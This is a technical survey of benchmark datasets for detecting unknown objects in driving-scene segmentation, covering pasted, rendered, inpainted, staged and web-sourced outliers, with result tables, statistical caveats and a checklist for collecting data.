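Bevandić and colleagues propose using whole-image detection to notice when a camera is covered, dirty or faulty. The abstract WildDash images suit this use because a close-up of a white wall resembles a blocked view, and a broken connection may deliver reception noise or an error message. In the 2019 benchmark run, both of their submitted models detected all the abstract and out-of-scope images, including those with content that has no ImageNet class, such as digital noise. One model labelled the people in the indoor photo and the other rejected them, and the WildDash rule accepts both results.

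A camera check needs one alarm decision per image, so it should be judged by how often the alarm sounds on usable images, not by pixel-level AP. At 30 frames per second, a false alarm on one frame in a thousand would mean 108 false alarms an hour. The 2019 two-output model tended to reject entire road images with strong overexposure or lens distortion, which would be a serious fault in a camera check.

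Partly covered lenses need their own test images. If mud covers a third of the lens, the model should reject only that region, because rejecting the whole image would also discard a usable view of the road. WildDash treats smudges on the windscreen as a hazard within ordinary images, where predicting void counts as an error. Anyone building a test set for camera faults therefore has to decide how much of the view can be blocked before the correct answer changes from normal labels to void.

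## Pasting outlier objects into known scenes

Pasting an object from another source into an ordinary scene tests whether a detector can flag the outlier without flagging its surroundings, which whole negative images cannot test. It also takes little extra labeling, because the outline used to cut out the object serves as its ground truth and the rest of the scene keeps its existing labels. However, editing leaves traces, such as hard borders or mismatched light, and a detector can score well by responding to those instead of the object.

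### The steps behind Fishyscapes Static

Blum and colleagues built Fishyscapes Static from Cityscapes scenes and objects from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Use the 500 validation images of Cityscapes as scenes.
2. Choose Pascal classes outside the Cityscapes list: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Cut the objects out along their outlines.
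3. Discard objects that the edge of their photograph cuts off and objects too small to see.
4. Give each object a random size and position, but keep it off the visible part of the camera car. Place mammals more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half.
5. Adjust the object to the look of Cityscapes images. Leave out shadows and scene lighting, which would require a 3D model of the object.
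6. Add synthetic fog to the scene, though not to the object, in a random share of the images.
7. Mark the object as outlier, the 19 classes as inlier and the original void regions as void.
8. Split the result into 30 public and 1,000 hidden images, with different objects in each part.

Objects can be pasted almost anywhere, so every part of the image is about equally likely to hold an outlier, and a detector gains little by raising its scores on the road. This can also produce impossible scenes, such as a sofa in the sky. Adding fog to the scene stops participants from finding the objects by comparing a test image with the public original. But the fog doesn't cover the pasted objects, so they may stand out for that reason alone.

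Static contains about 45 million outlier pixels and 1.8 billion inlier pixels, so random scores give an AP of about 2.5 percent. Blum and colleagues kept the public part small so that participants could not learn the editing procedure from it. Detectors mostly kept their order on the hidden images, so the public part is good enough for choosing between settings. It is not good enough for predicting a hidden score, since one version of their density detector had an AP of 39.2 percent on the public images and 55.4 percent on the hidden ones.

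Static is still in use. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* compares detectors on five test sets, including Static.

### Fishyscapes Web and its changing edits

Detectors can overfit to a fixed set of twelve classes. For Fishyscapes Web, a script therefore searches the internet by keyword for recently uploaded images with a transparent background, and a person removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. Blum and colleagues planned to create a new set every three months and rerun all previously submitted detectors on it, since nobody could have tuned those detectors to images uploaded later.

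The editing changed along with the objects. Both the March and June 2019 sets have softened object borders, brightness adjusted to the pixels underneath, and added colour noise. For June, Blum and colleagues changed the colour correction and added motion blur, blur that depends on the object's position, and a glow that imitates overexposure. The AP of some detectors then fell sharply:

| Detector | Web, March 2019 (AP, %) | Web, June 2019 (AP, %) |
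|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Void classifier | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Learned density, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 |
| Learned density, several layers | 78.9 | 41.9 |

The objects differ too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the editing. But the first three detectors ran on the same images and did no worse in June, so the new objects were probably not simply harder. Blum and colleagues conclude that the density detectors are sensitive to visual appearance. In March, these detectors were probably responding in part to pasted pixels that were too sharp or had the wrong colours. A Fishyscapes Web score is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the set.

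### Detecting the paste instead of the object

Hendrycks and colleagues object that pasted objects differ from the scene in edges, orientation and lighting, and that forensic software for detecting manipulated photographs can find these differences. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) rejects objects pasted into Cityscapes images as a test because of their improper scale and hard borders.

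Bevandić and colleagues had already measured the problem in 2018. For their test with large pasted animals, they had resized each animal to cover at least 10 percent of the image, and resizing leaves traces of its own. They therefore built a second set of 31 images, using only animals that covered at least 1 percent of the scene without resizing. Their best detector, trained partly on pasted ImageNet objects, reached an AP of 78.58 percent on this set, while no other detector exceeded 10 percent.

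They then made three control sets by pasting known objects, such as cars, without any adjustment. In these sets, the pasted pixels count as positives although they are inliers, so a high AP means that the detector responds to something other than an unknown class.

| Pasted content | Images | Best detector (AP, %) | Detector trained without pasting (AP, %) | Highest possible chance level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
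| Cityscapes object in another Cityscapes image | 288 | 7.62 | 2.39 | 4.2 |
| Vistas object in a Cityscapes image | 1,543 | 34.12 | 9.14 | 12.8 |
| Vistas object moved within its own image | 1,873 | 19.74 | 3.56 | 5.8 |

A control score should be compared with its base rate, the share of pasted pixels, because that is the AP of random scores. Bevandić and colleagues give only a minimum: each pasted object covers at least 0.5 percent of its image. The last column of the table is an upper limit calculated from their other results. Suppose a detector ranks every pasted pixel below all other pixels. If the base rate is $\pi$, its precision at recall $r$ is $r\pi/(1-\pi+r\pi)$, and the area under that curve is the lowest AP anyone can get:

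$$\mathrm{AP}_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{1-\pi} \approx \frac{\pi}{2}$$

The base rate can therefore be at most about twice the lowest AP of any detector on the same images. For objects moved within one image, the lowest AP was 2.92 percent, so the base rate is at most 5.8 percent, and the best detector's 19.74 percent is at least 3.4 times chance. This ratio is at least 2.7 for Vistas objects in Cityscapes and at least 1.8 for Cityscapes objects. The true ratios are probably higher, since few detectors rank pasted objects last.

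The detector in the fourth column was trained with road images from the same source, but with whole ImageNet photographs instead of pasted objects. Its control scores are much lower, which suggests that the best detector learned from pasted objects to recognise pasting as well as unfamiliar content. Bevandić and colleagues saw the best detector mark the borders of some pasted known objects, and they concede that its results on pasted animals may be too optimistic.

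Comparing the controls can also show that a detector is responding to the camera. A detector trained with inliers only from Cityscapes had an AP of 45.48 percent on Vistas objects pasted into Cityscapes images, but 2.15 percent on pasted Cityscapes objects. Both sets of objects have cut edges, so edges cannot explain the difference, and the detector was instead rejecting pixels from a different camera.

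The difference between 78.58 and 34.12 does not isolate the effect of novelty, because the sets also differ in scenes, object sizes and base rates. The controls also place known objects at random, so a high score may reflect an implausible position, such as a car in the sky, rather than the object's pasted edges. A cleaner design pastes known and unknown objects into the same images, at the same sizes and plausible positions and with the same edits, and counts the known ones as inliers. Any response by the detector to the editing then directly lowers the AP.

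### Why scores fall on real photographs

Blum and colleagues paired Static with Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a set of real photographs of small objects on the road, partly to expose detectors that respond to editing. Their 2019 results differ greatly between the two:

| Detector | Static, AP (%) | Lost and Found, AP (%) | Static, FPR95 (%) | Lost and Found, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5 | 0.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
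| Softmax confidence | 12.9 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| Learned density, several layers | 62.1 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 47.2 |
| Dirichlet network | 31.3 | 34.3 | 84.6 | 47.4 |

Part of the drop in AP occurs simply because outliers make up a smaller share of the pixels. Suppose a detector catches half of the outlier pixels and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the inlier pixels. Its precision is 72 percent if outliers make up 2.5 percent of the pixels, but only 23 percent if they make up 0.3 percent.

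FPR95 does not depend on how rare the outliers are, so it helps separate the effect of rarity on AP from a real decline in detection. The void classifier's FPR95 barely changes, which suggests that rarity explains much of its fall in AP. The learned density detector does perform worse on the photographs, where it flags 47.2 percent of inlier pixels at 95 percent recall, up from 17.4 percent.

There are at least three possible reasons. The objects in Lost and Found are usually very small. The camera setup matches Cityscapes, but the scenery differs, with housing areas, industrial areas and large car parks. The photographs also contain no editing traces. Blum and colleagues suggest the first two reasons. They support the second by noting many false alarms in places that look unlike Cityscapes, where the segmentation network also made errors. The Dirichlet network, which predicts a distribution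 over class probabilities and learns to keep it flat on void regions, performed better in such places and was the only detector in the table to improve. The drop in performance between the two Web sets suggests that editing matters as well.

Further tests could measure how much each cause contributes, which the published scores cannot show. Pasting smaller objects into the same Cityscapes scenes would isolate the effect of size. Running the detector on Lost and Found scenes without objects would show how many false alarms the scenery causes. Pasting in known objects with the same edits would show how the detector responds to the editing itself.

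Recent detectors have narrowed the gap. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.26 percent on Static and 93.12 percent on Lost and Found for its own method, compared with 92.08 and 58.81 percent for the older PEBAL. These numbers are not comparable with those from 2019, since the same table lists softmax confidence at 26.77 percent on Static. Detectors in that table can also rank differently on the two sets. On Static, the standardized max logits detector scores 66.72 percent, compared with 27.37 percent for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a feature vector lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis detector leads on Lost and Found, with 56.57 percent to 22.74 percent.

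### Rendering the outlier with the scene

For StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues avoided pasting altogether by placing 3D models of outlier objects in the virtual towns of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They rendered object and street together, so light, orientation and weather match throughout the image. The training set has 5,125 images from three towns, the validation set has 1,031 images without outliers from a fourth, and the test set has 1,500 images from two more, with 250 different outlier models.

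Rendering solves the problems of edges and lighting, but the scenes can still be implausible. The inserted objects include whales, submarines and bowling pins, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that sizes and positions may not be realistic. The test also requires a network trained on the simulated towns, because every pixel would be unfamiliar to one trained on Cityscapes.

The ranking of detectors on StreetHazards partly matches the ranking on BDD-Anomaly, a set of real photographs with withheld classes. The largest logit came first on both, with an AP of 10.6 percent on the rendered scenes and 5.4 percent on the photographs, and dropout came second with 7.5 and 4.3 percent. But a detector with a separately trained confidence output came last on StreetHazards at 1.5 percent and third on BDD-Anomaly at 3.9 percent. This comparison can't establish that results on rendered scenes predict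 results on real ones, because it covers only six detectors and the two benchmarks use different outliers and separately trained networks.

### Drawing outliers with generative models

Inpainting models redraw part of a photograph to fit a text prompt. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) uses one to add objects to existing street scenes. First, a text-prompted segmentation model finds the road, and the program selects a random region within it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then fills the region from a prompt such as "A good photo of" followed by the object's name. The segmentation model outlines the new object, and the program discards the image if the model cannot find one. The program then blends the object into the original photograph with a soft-edged mask, which preserves some shadows and reflections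 and undoes unwanted changes elsewhere.

Choosing the road as the location helps only modestly. People who compared image pairs found the road placement more realistic in 43 percent of cases and the random placement more realistic in 18 percent, with no clear preference in the rest. A second pass of the generator over the finished image usually brought no improvement, and in a quarter of cases it added visible faults, such as garbled text on signs.

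De Jorge and colleagues made three test sets this way from Cityscapes and two other driving datasets, with the same 25 outlier types in each, including suitcases, mattresses and bears. They also inpainted known objects such as cars, people and bicycles, so a detector that flags everything the generator drew loses precision. They credit Fishyscapes with this safeguard, although the 2019 procedure for Fishyscapes Static does not include it.

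A better image generator does not necessarily produce better outliers, because an outlier test needs objects that do not suit the scene. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, a 2025 dataset paper, uses Stable Diffusion and reports that stronger models such as Flux and Qwen Image tend to generate objects that fit the scene and offer less precise control over where the object appears.

### Whether generated outliers predict real scores

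The most direct evidence comes from Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They inpainted 42 types of object into Cityscapes scenes to make 23,040 images, then selected 656 realistic ones by hand. They tested 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on these images and on the RoadAnomaly21 photographs. For each network, they computed outlier scores from softmax entropy and from the largest logit.

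On the hand-picked images, the correlation between generated and real results was about 0.8 for several metrics, including FPR95, and somewhat weaker on the full set. As a control, Loiseau and colleagues inpainted cars, and the networks responded to them much as they did to real cars. This suggests that generated pixels alone do not raise the outlier score of an ordinary segmentation network.

The result supports using generated images to compare networks, within limits. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained ($1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$), and it does not show whether the scores themselves match. The 40 networks range from small, old designs to large, recent ones, and a high correlation is easier to reach across such a wide range than among networks that perform similarly. None of the networks was trained on auxiliary outlier data, so the study does not show how a detector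 that has learned to look for inserted objects would behave. The object list also contains "baby", which fits the Cityscapes class "person" and should count as an inlier.

For detectors that do train on inserted objects, the results of de Jorge and colleagues give reason for caution. They trained RPL, a detector that adds a small module to a fixed segmentation network, once with pasted COCO objects and once with inpainted objects of the same classes:

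| Test set | Outliers | Trained on pasted objects (AP, %) | Trained on inpainted objects (AP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainted Cityscapes | Generated | 88.4 | 94.3 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 89.6 | 95.1 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Real | 58.4 | 69.2 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Real | 78.3 | 68.0 |

Inpainted training objects improved the scores on generated and pasted outliers and on Lost and Found, but made them worse on RoadAnomaly21, where FPR95 rose from 18.1 to 46.8 percent. De Jorge and colleagues suspect that the web photographs in that set differ too much from Cityscapes for realistic training objects to help. Someone who had tested only on generated images would have expected an improvement on RoadAnomaly21. On Static, where the outliers are pasted, training on inpainted objects worked better than training on pasted ones, which suggests that RPL does not succeed there mainly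 by recognising cut-out edges.

Later work generates the scene as well as the object. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises pasted objects for mismatched colour and brightness, and earlier inpainting for implausible size and position. Its program generates a street from a label map and a description of the weather, then inpaints an outlier in a drivable area. The test set has 1,200 images with 93 outlier types. Since the street is generated too, a detector cannot succeed just by telling generated pixels from photographed ones, although the object is still generated in a separate pass.

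Liu and colleagues report that training on their images improves results on real photographs. For RbA, AP on the older RoadAnomaly set rose from 78.27 to 81.32 percent. This gain is weak evidence that the images make a good test, because training gains do not depend much on realism. Loiseau and colleagues trained RbA on their own inpainted images and got an AP on RoadAnomaly21 of 84.9 percent with the hand-picked images and 84.8 percent with the full set. The selection did matter when the images were used for testing. Liu and colleagues also describe their test images as a selection from the 10,230 training images. Training a detector on ClimaOoD therefore requires removing the test images first, since its score may otherwise reflect memory of them.

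## Collecting photographs of real unexpected objects

Photographs of real objects in real places contain no editing traces, and their light, shadows and scale are correct. They are hard to get because unexpected objects are rare in ordinary recordings. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) drove on public roads for several hours, but only two of their 70 sequences show objects they came across by chance. They placed the objects in the other 68 themselves. Other collectors look for photographs on the web or search datasets recorded for another purpose.

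### Staging objects on a road

Lost and Found is the oldest of the staged sets and the basis of several later ones. *Lost and Found* (2016) describes 112 video sequences in which a car approaches items on the road. The sequences show 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings, chosen for uneven surfaces, distant objects and strong changes of light. Two cameras 21 centimetres apart recorded each sequence, so detectors can also use depth. The labels outline every obstacle closely but the free road only coarsely.

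*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes these streets as too similar to Cityscapes, although Blum and colleagues found false alarms there. It adds a small collection of seven scenes with other road surfaces and objects.

RoadObstacle21 has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany. Chan and colleagues photographed 222 of them and reused 105 from an earlier collection. Each image shows its obstacles at a single distance, surrounded by road, and the set includes snow, dirty roads and darkness. Chan and colleagues excluded a further 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather from their experiments because the conditions differ so much from the training data.

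Staging makes labelling easier, since the collectors know what they put on the road and can check in advance that it is new. Nekrasov and colleagues went through the leftover categories of two training datasets, which include benches, rubbish bins and debris, and picked objects that appear in neither dataset. For safety, one lookout stood at each end of a quiet, slow road. A third person placed the object, and a fourth drove past at no more than 50 kilometres per hour. If a lookout reported a vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object.

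The method favours empty streets and objects that people can carry and that cause little harm if a car hits them. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues criticise earlier sets for their clear daylight and their bare roads and car parks without other traffic. On a bare road, a detector can succeed by flagging anything that interrupts the asphalt, so success there is little evidence that it would find the same object between parked scooters and a market stall.

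### Gathering photographs from the web

RoadAnomaly21 uses photographs from the web because some unexpected objects, such as elephants, are hard to stage. Chan and colleagues started from the older RoadAnomaly set, dropped images with poor quality or no clear road scene, corrected the labels and added 68 new images to reach 100. The outliers include cows, tractors, tents and a piano. Labelling these photographs takes more judgement than labelling a staged road because the annotators must decide about the whole scene, including background that fits no class.

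People usually photograph an unusual object because it caught their attention, so it tends to be close to the camera and near the centre of the image. The average outlier region sizes fit this explanation, at 4.12 percent of the image in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.10 percent in RoadObstacle21. A car's camera would first record an elephant as a small shape far ahead, when a warning is most useful, but web photographs rarely test detection at that distance.

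Web photographs come from many cameras and countries, so a detector may give a high outlier score because the place is unfamiliar, not because of the object. Some of the images may also be in the detector's pretraining data, since they were already public. Dataset builders also need to check usage rights. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, RoadAnomaly21 carries several Creative Commons licences, while the staged RoadObstacle21 has one.

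### Searching existing datasets

To build ADE-OoD, the benchmark with 150 known classes from ADE20k, Galesso and colleagues used a program to pick ADE20k images with large unlabelled regions. They also browsed OpenImages, a large public photo collection, for objects that ADE20k has no label for. They discarded unclear cases by hand, then ran current segmentation models on the remaining images and inspected the output. The final set has 27 images from ADE20k and 84 from OpenImages.

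For the ADE20k images, the existing "unlabelled" region was checked and used as the outlier mask. For the other images, the annotators clicked on points in each object, and Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever a user points at, generated the mask. The annotators outlined objects and their parts separately, then merged the results and removed specks and holes.

One part of CODA, a 2022 family of driving datasets, automated more of the search. It was built from recordings with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, a program grouped the laser points into clusters, located these in the camera image and kept the ones that an object detector could not classify. People then removed false candidates and added missing objects. CODA has only bounding boxes, so it cannot support pixel-level scoring. Nekrasov and colleagues also object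 that its outliers, such as traffic cones and barriers, may occur in the training data of the same datasets.

Every search method biases the collection toward certain objects. Searching for large unlabelled regions yields large objects, and searching for things that one detector cannot classify yields that detector's failures. Inspecting model output before accepting an image can also introduce bias. If collectors prefer images on which the models fail, the set becomes harder for those models than for others, and a new design can appear better than it is.

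### Counting scenes and object types instead of frames

The number of images in a dataset is a poor measure of how much it tests. The counts in the table come from Chan and colleagues, except for the 375 images in the Fishyscapes version, which Blum and colleagues report. The Small Obstacle set contains camera and lidar data from scenes staged in India. The table includes BDD-Anomaly, which withholds known classes, for comparison.

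| Test set | Images | Distinct scenes | Outlier types | Outlier share of all pixels (%) | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | 0.12 | No |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 375 | 12 | 7 | 0.23 | For 275 images |
| Small Obstacle | 491 | 2 | 6 | 0.07 | No |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | 0.12 | Yes |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 13.83 | Yes |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 810 | 3 | 0.83 | No |

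Lost and Found has about 93 images per scene because its images are video frames. If a detector misses a grey crate on grey asphalt, it will probably miss it in dozens of neighbouring frames, so a single cause counts as dozens of failures in the score. RoadAnomaly21 has a twelfth as many images but more than seven times as many scenes and almost three times as many types of object.

A short calculation shows how little a few types can establish. Suppose a detector has a probability $q$ of failing on a type of object chosen at random. It then succeeds on all $n$ types in a test with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

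$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

$q_{\max}$ is 28 percent for 9 object types and 11 percent for 26, however many frames show each object. These limits are optimistic because collectors don't choose objects at random from everything that could lie on a road. BDD-Anomaly has the opposite weakness to Lost and Found, with 810 scenes but only three object types.

These counts are uncertain. For the whole of Lost and Found, the original paper lists 37 obstacle types and Bogdoll and colleagues list 42. Huang and colleagues call the nine in the test part "previously unseen", so the number may leave out types that also occur in the training part. If so, the test images contain more types than the table shows, but a detector tuned on the training part will have been tuned with images of some of them. Dataset makers can prevent this confusion by publishing a list of objects and the scenes where each appears.

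Video sequences can still show how far away a detector first reacts to an object, because each sequence shows one object at many distances as the camera approaches it. For this purpose, it makes sense to report one result per sequence.

### How Fishyscapes relabelled Lost and Found

The original Lost and Found labels cover only the objects and the road, and everything else is unscored. Blum and colleagues considered this too easy, because most objects differ clearly from asphalt in texture. Telling an object from building fronts is harder. They therefore labelled the rest of each image too, marking the Cityscapes classes as background and other content as void. To limit the work, they labelled at least every sixth frame of the repetitive sequences. They also removed images without objects and, as described earlier, the sequences with children and bicycles. The 100 public and 275 hidden images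 come from different locations.

The relabelling made it possible to measure false alarms away from the road. According to Chan and colleagues, inliers make up 15 percent of all pixels in Lost and Found and 81 percent in the Fishyscapes version.

The relabeling also made the chance level of average precision (AP) almost three times lower, because outliers are 0.78 percent of the scored pixels under the original labels ($0.12/(0.12+15.31)$) and 0.28 percent under the new ones. AP values from the two versions therefore cannot be compared.

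The Fishyscapes version leaves out the images without objects, so it cannot be used to measure how often a detector raises an alarm on an empty road, which is the usual case on a drive.

Images that are labeled in full can be used to test the detection of unknown objects across the whole scene or only on the road. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* used the Fishyscapes images to test road obstacle detection by scoring only the drivable area. Datasets that label only the drivable area cannot be used for whole-scene tests without new annotation.

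### Ordinary and outlier labels in the same image

ISSU, the dataset of Laskar and colleagues, keeps the 19 classes separate instead of merging them into one background label. Its images come from existing recordings of Indian roads. *IDD* (2018), which introduced one of the sources, explains that these scenes are demanding because road users follow traffic rules less closely and even common classes vary widely in appearance.

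The dataset has 980 single test images and 1,140 labelled frames of consumer dashcam video. Another 3,436 training images and 762 validation images let a detector learn what ordinary Indian traffic looks like before the test. Outliers cover 2.18 percent of the pixels in the single images and 1.20 percent in the video frames. They include tyres, water tanks, animals, fruit for sale, heaps of sand and deep potholes.

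Seven annotators trained until they matched Cityscapes labels with 95 percent accuracy, then worked for two months. They marked outliers only on the road or within about two metres of it, judging the distance by eye, and labelled unknown content further away as void. They also labelled familiar local objects that fit no class, such as auto-rickshaws and banners, as void. This keeps everyday traffic from counting as an outlier, but it also excludes some of the content that a model trained on European streets is most likely to get wrong.

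Because each pixel keeps its class, the same images support several tests. In one, every pixel with a class or outlier label counts. In another, only road and outlier pixels count. Laskar and colleagues ran both on the single images, with detectors trained on the Indian data:

| Detector | Whole image, AP (%) | Road only, AP (%) | Whole image, FPR95 (%) | Road only, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
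| PixOOD | 20.3 | 93.1 | 39.4 | 4.3 |
| EAM | 77.1 | 94.5 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

PixOOD scores individual pixels, while EAM scores whole masks and, in this version, uses no auxiliary outlier data. They perform almost equally on the road, but over the whole image PixOOD wrongly flags a share of inlier pixels nearly seven times as large as EAM's. Part of the fall in AP comes from the extra inlier pixels, but the rise in FPR95 shows that there are also false alarms beside the road, which road-only labels would have missed.

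The class labels also let researchers measure how much a detector harms ordinary segmentation by rejecting known content. For RbA with auxiliary outlier data, the average IoU on the known classes fell from 72.9 percent without rejection to 67.8 percent when the threshold caught 95 percent of outlier pixels and wrong rejections counted as errors. Scores fell much further for detectors trained on Cityscapes because of domain shift.

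### Do results on road scenes carry over to other images?

The ADE-OoD benchmark contains 111 images from homes, streets, parks and other places. Its outliers include kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets, and its 150 known classes make the inliers far more varied than those in a street scene. Galesso and colleagues compared several detectors on it, including their own, DOoD. DOoD adds noise to the features of an image patch and measures how badly a network trained on inlier features estimates that noise. Another detector, cDNP, measures the distance from a patch's features to the nearest features from training.

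| Detector | RoadAnomaly21, AP (%) | ADE-OoD, AP (%) | RoadAnomaly21, FPR95 (%) | ADE-OoD, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | 93.4 | 28.2 | 6.9 | 82.7 |
| DOoD | 90.8 | 63.0 | 8.4 | 36.5 |
| cDNP | 88.9 | 62.4 | 11.4 | 39.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 86.5 |
| RbA | 86.1 | 66.8 | 15.9 | 82.4 |

The ranking of detectors on road scenes does not hold on ADE-OoD. Maskomaly leads on RoadAnomaly21 but comes second to last on ADE-OoD, while RbA moves from last to first by AP. Galesso and colleagues attribute Mask2Anomaly's sharp drop to a rule that lowers the outlier scores of background classes other than road. The rule suits driving, but in a kitchen or a park, unknown content can resemble any background, so the rule suppresses correct detections. The results on the two benchmarks are not fully comparable, because the road version of Mask2Anomaly trained on auxiliary outlier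 data and all detectors used ready-made ADE20k networks for ADE-OoD.

RbA has the highest AP on ADE-OoD but flags 82 percent of inliers at 95 percent recall. Its scores are smooth within each object, and Galesso and colleagues show an example in which it misses an outlier. When a detector gives a whole object a low score, the threshold must be lowered a lot to recover those pixels, which would explain the high false-positive rate. The two detectors that work on features, DOoD and cDNP, have the fewest false alarms.

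With 111 images, small differences mean little. Galesso and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten random subsets, each with 90 percent of the images, and found standard deviations of 1.6 points of AP for cDNP and 2.1 for DOoD. They conclude that the benchmark is about as stable as others. But such subsets share most of their images, so they vary less than fresh samples would. For a simple average over $n$ images, the spread across subsets of size $0.9n$ is

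$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.9}{0.9}}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread between single images and $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the usual standard error. AP is not a simple average, but the same factor suggests a real uncertainty of roughly 5 to 6 points. The order of RbA, DOoD and cDNP by AP is therefore open, whereas the fall of Maskomaly and Mask2Anomaly is far too large to be chance.

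Galesso and colleagues also looked at the labels that two segmentation networks gave to the unknown objects. The networks often chose a common neighbouring class that looks nothing like the object, such as wall, building or person. In other cases they chose something similar, such as a tent for a parachute or a minibike for a Segway. The forced choice that makes a network label a tiger on a road as a "person" therefore also causes errors in scenes that have nothing to do with driving.

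Galesso and colleagues also ran a small trial on aerial and satellite images. They trained the networks on one land-cover dataset and tested whether the networks could reject classes that occur only in another, including aeroplanes, ships and tanks. DOoD reached an AP of 48.4 percent and cDNP 39.7 percent. Galesso and colleagues call these results early. Some of the errors may reflect the change of source, since the training and test images come from different datasets.

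### Lidar and other recent collections

Spotting the Unexpected moves the task from pixels to three-dimensional points. Its data come from a car with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. Of the 70 sequences, 19 are for validation and 51 form a hidden test set. A scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to an outlier. An ensemble of three networks had the highest AP, 5.17 percent, with an FPR95 of 58.05 percent. RbA, which is strong on photographs, had an AP of 0.81 percent. The networks often confidently assigned large outliers to a known class, such as "other vehicle" for a chair on the road.

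Nekrasov and colleagues labelled points up to 150 metres away but scored only those within 50 metres, the range of the labels in their main training dataset. They also ignored objects with fewer than five points. The test therefore leaves out distant objects, which a driver at high speed would need to spot early to have time to react.

Later papers that use the set include *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) calls it the only available real-world dataset of its kind. To complement it, the paper inserts computer models of objects into real scans and adjusts their points to match the sensor's beam pattern. One of the resulting sets has 6,019 scans, about 40 percent of which contain an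 outlier in the single-object version. Unlike Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this set keeps scans without outliers, but inserting objects may again leave editing traces.

Liu and colleagues mention ComsAmy, a set of driving photographs that covers more kinds of scene and weather than earlier collections but has only 468 images. They cite the small size of such sets as a reason to generate test images instead.

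### A checklist for planning a collection

1. Set targets for scenes and object types before setting one for images. Show each object in several scenes and several objects in each scene, so that a failure can be traced to the object or to the place.
2. List what the training images contain, including their void and "other" categories, and drop candidate objects that appear there.
3. Combine sources. Stage small objects at measured distances, search recordings for animals and odd vehicles, and report a separate score for each source.
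4. On a public road, post lookouts, choose a quiet street and agree on when to stop. Check whether the local authority requires a permit.
5. Record every scene without the object as well, and keep those frames in the test.
6. Label the whole image with known classes, outlier and void. A road-only test can use the same labels later.
7. Budget for annotation. Spotting the Unexpected took about six hours per sequence, or some 420 hours for all 70, which is over 17 weeks for three people working eight hours a week.
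8. Have a second person check each image, then run several different detectors to find objects that both people missed. Correct the labels where necessary, but never keep or drop an image because of a detector's score.
9. Split the public and hidden parts by location and by object type. Neighbouring frames must stay on the same side.
10. Blur faces and number plates, record the licence of every image, and publish the counts of scenes and object types with the data.

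## Covering content outside ImageNet and other training sources

Many detectors learn to reject objects from ImageNet or COCO, and test builders often take their outliers from similar collections. A detector may then score well because it remembers the training outliers rather than because it can reject unforeseen objects. For example, all twelve outlier classes in Fishyscapes Static come from Pascal and also exist in COCO, the usual source of auxiliary outlier data.

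Training on COCO remains common. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) blends COCO objects into Cityscapes images to train its detector. The rules of *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark that scores each outlier object separately, explicitly allow such data. Chan and colleagues mark the detectors that require outlier data in their result tables, but readers cannot tell from the mark which test objects those data cover.

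Outlier exposure trains a detector on auxiliary outliers, but its definition does not require these to differ from the test outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues for strictly separating the two, because a model can otherwise memorise signatures of the test sources and get an inflated score. Its benchmark divides the outlier datasets into groups, and a detector tested on one group must take its auxiliary data from a different group.

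### The 2019 call for larger and more varied test sets

In 2019, Bevandić and colleagues called for much larger negative test sets with diverse content from outside ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet on which they had trained their own detectors. On WildDash images, both detectors still rejected toy bricks, digital noise, text and the visible part of the camera car (the "ego-vehicle"), none of which has its own ImageNet-1k class. A detector trained on a broad collection can apparently learn to reject some content that the collection lacks.

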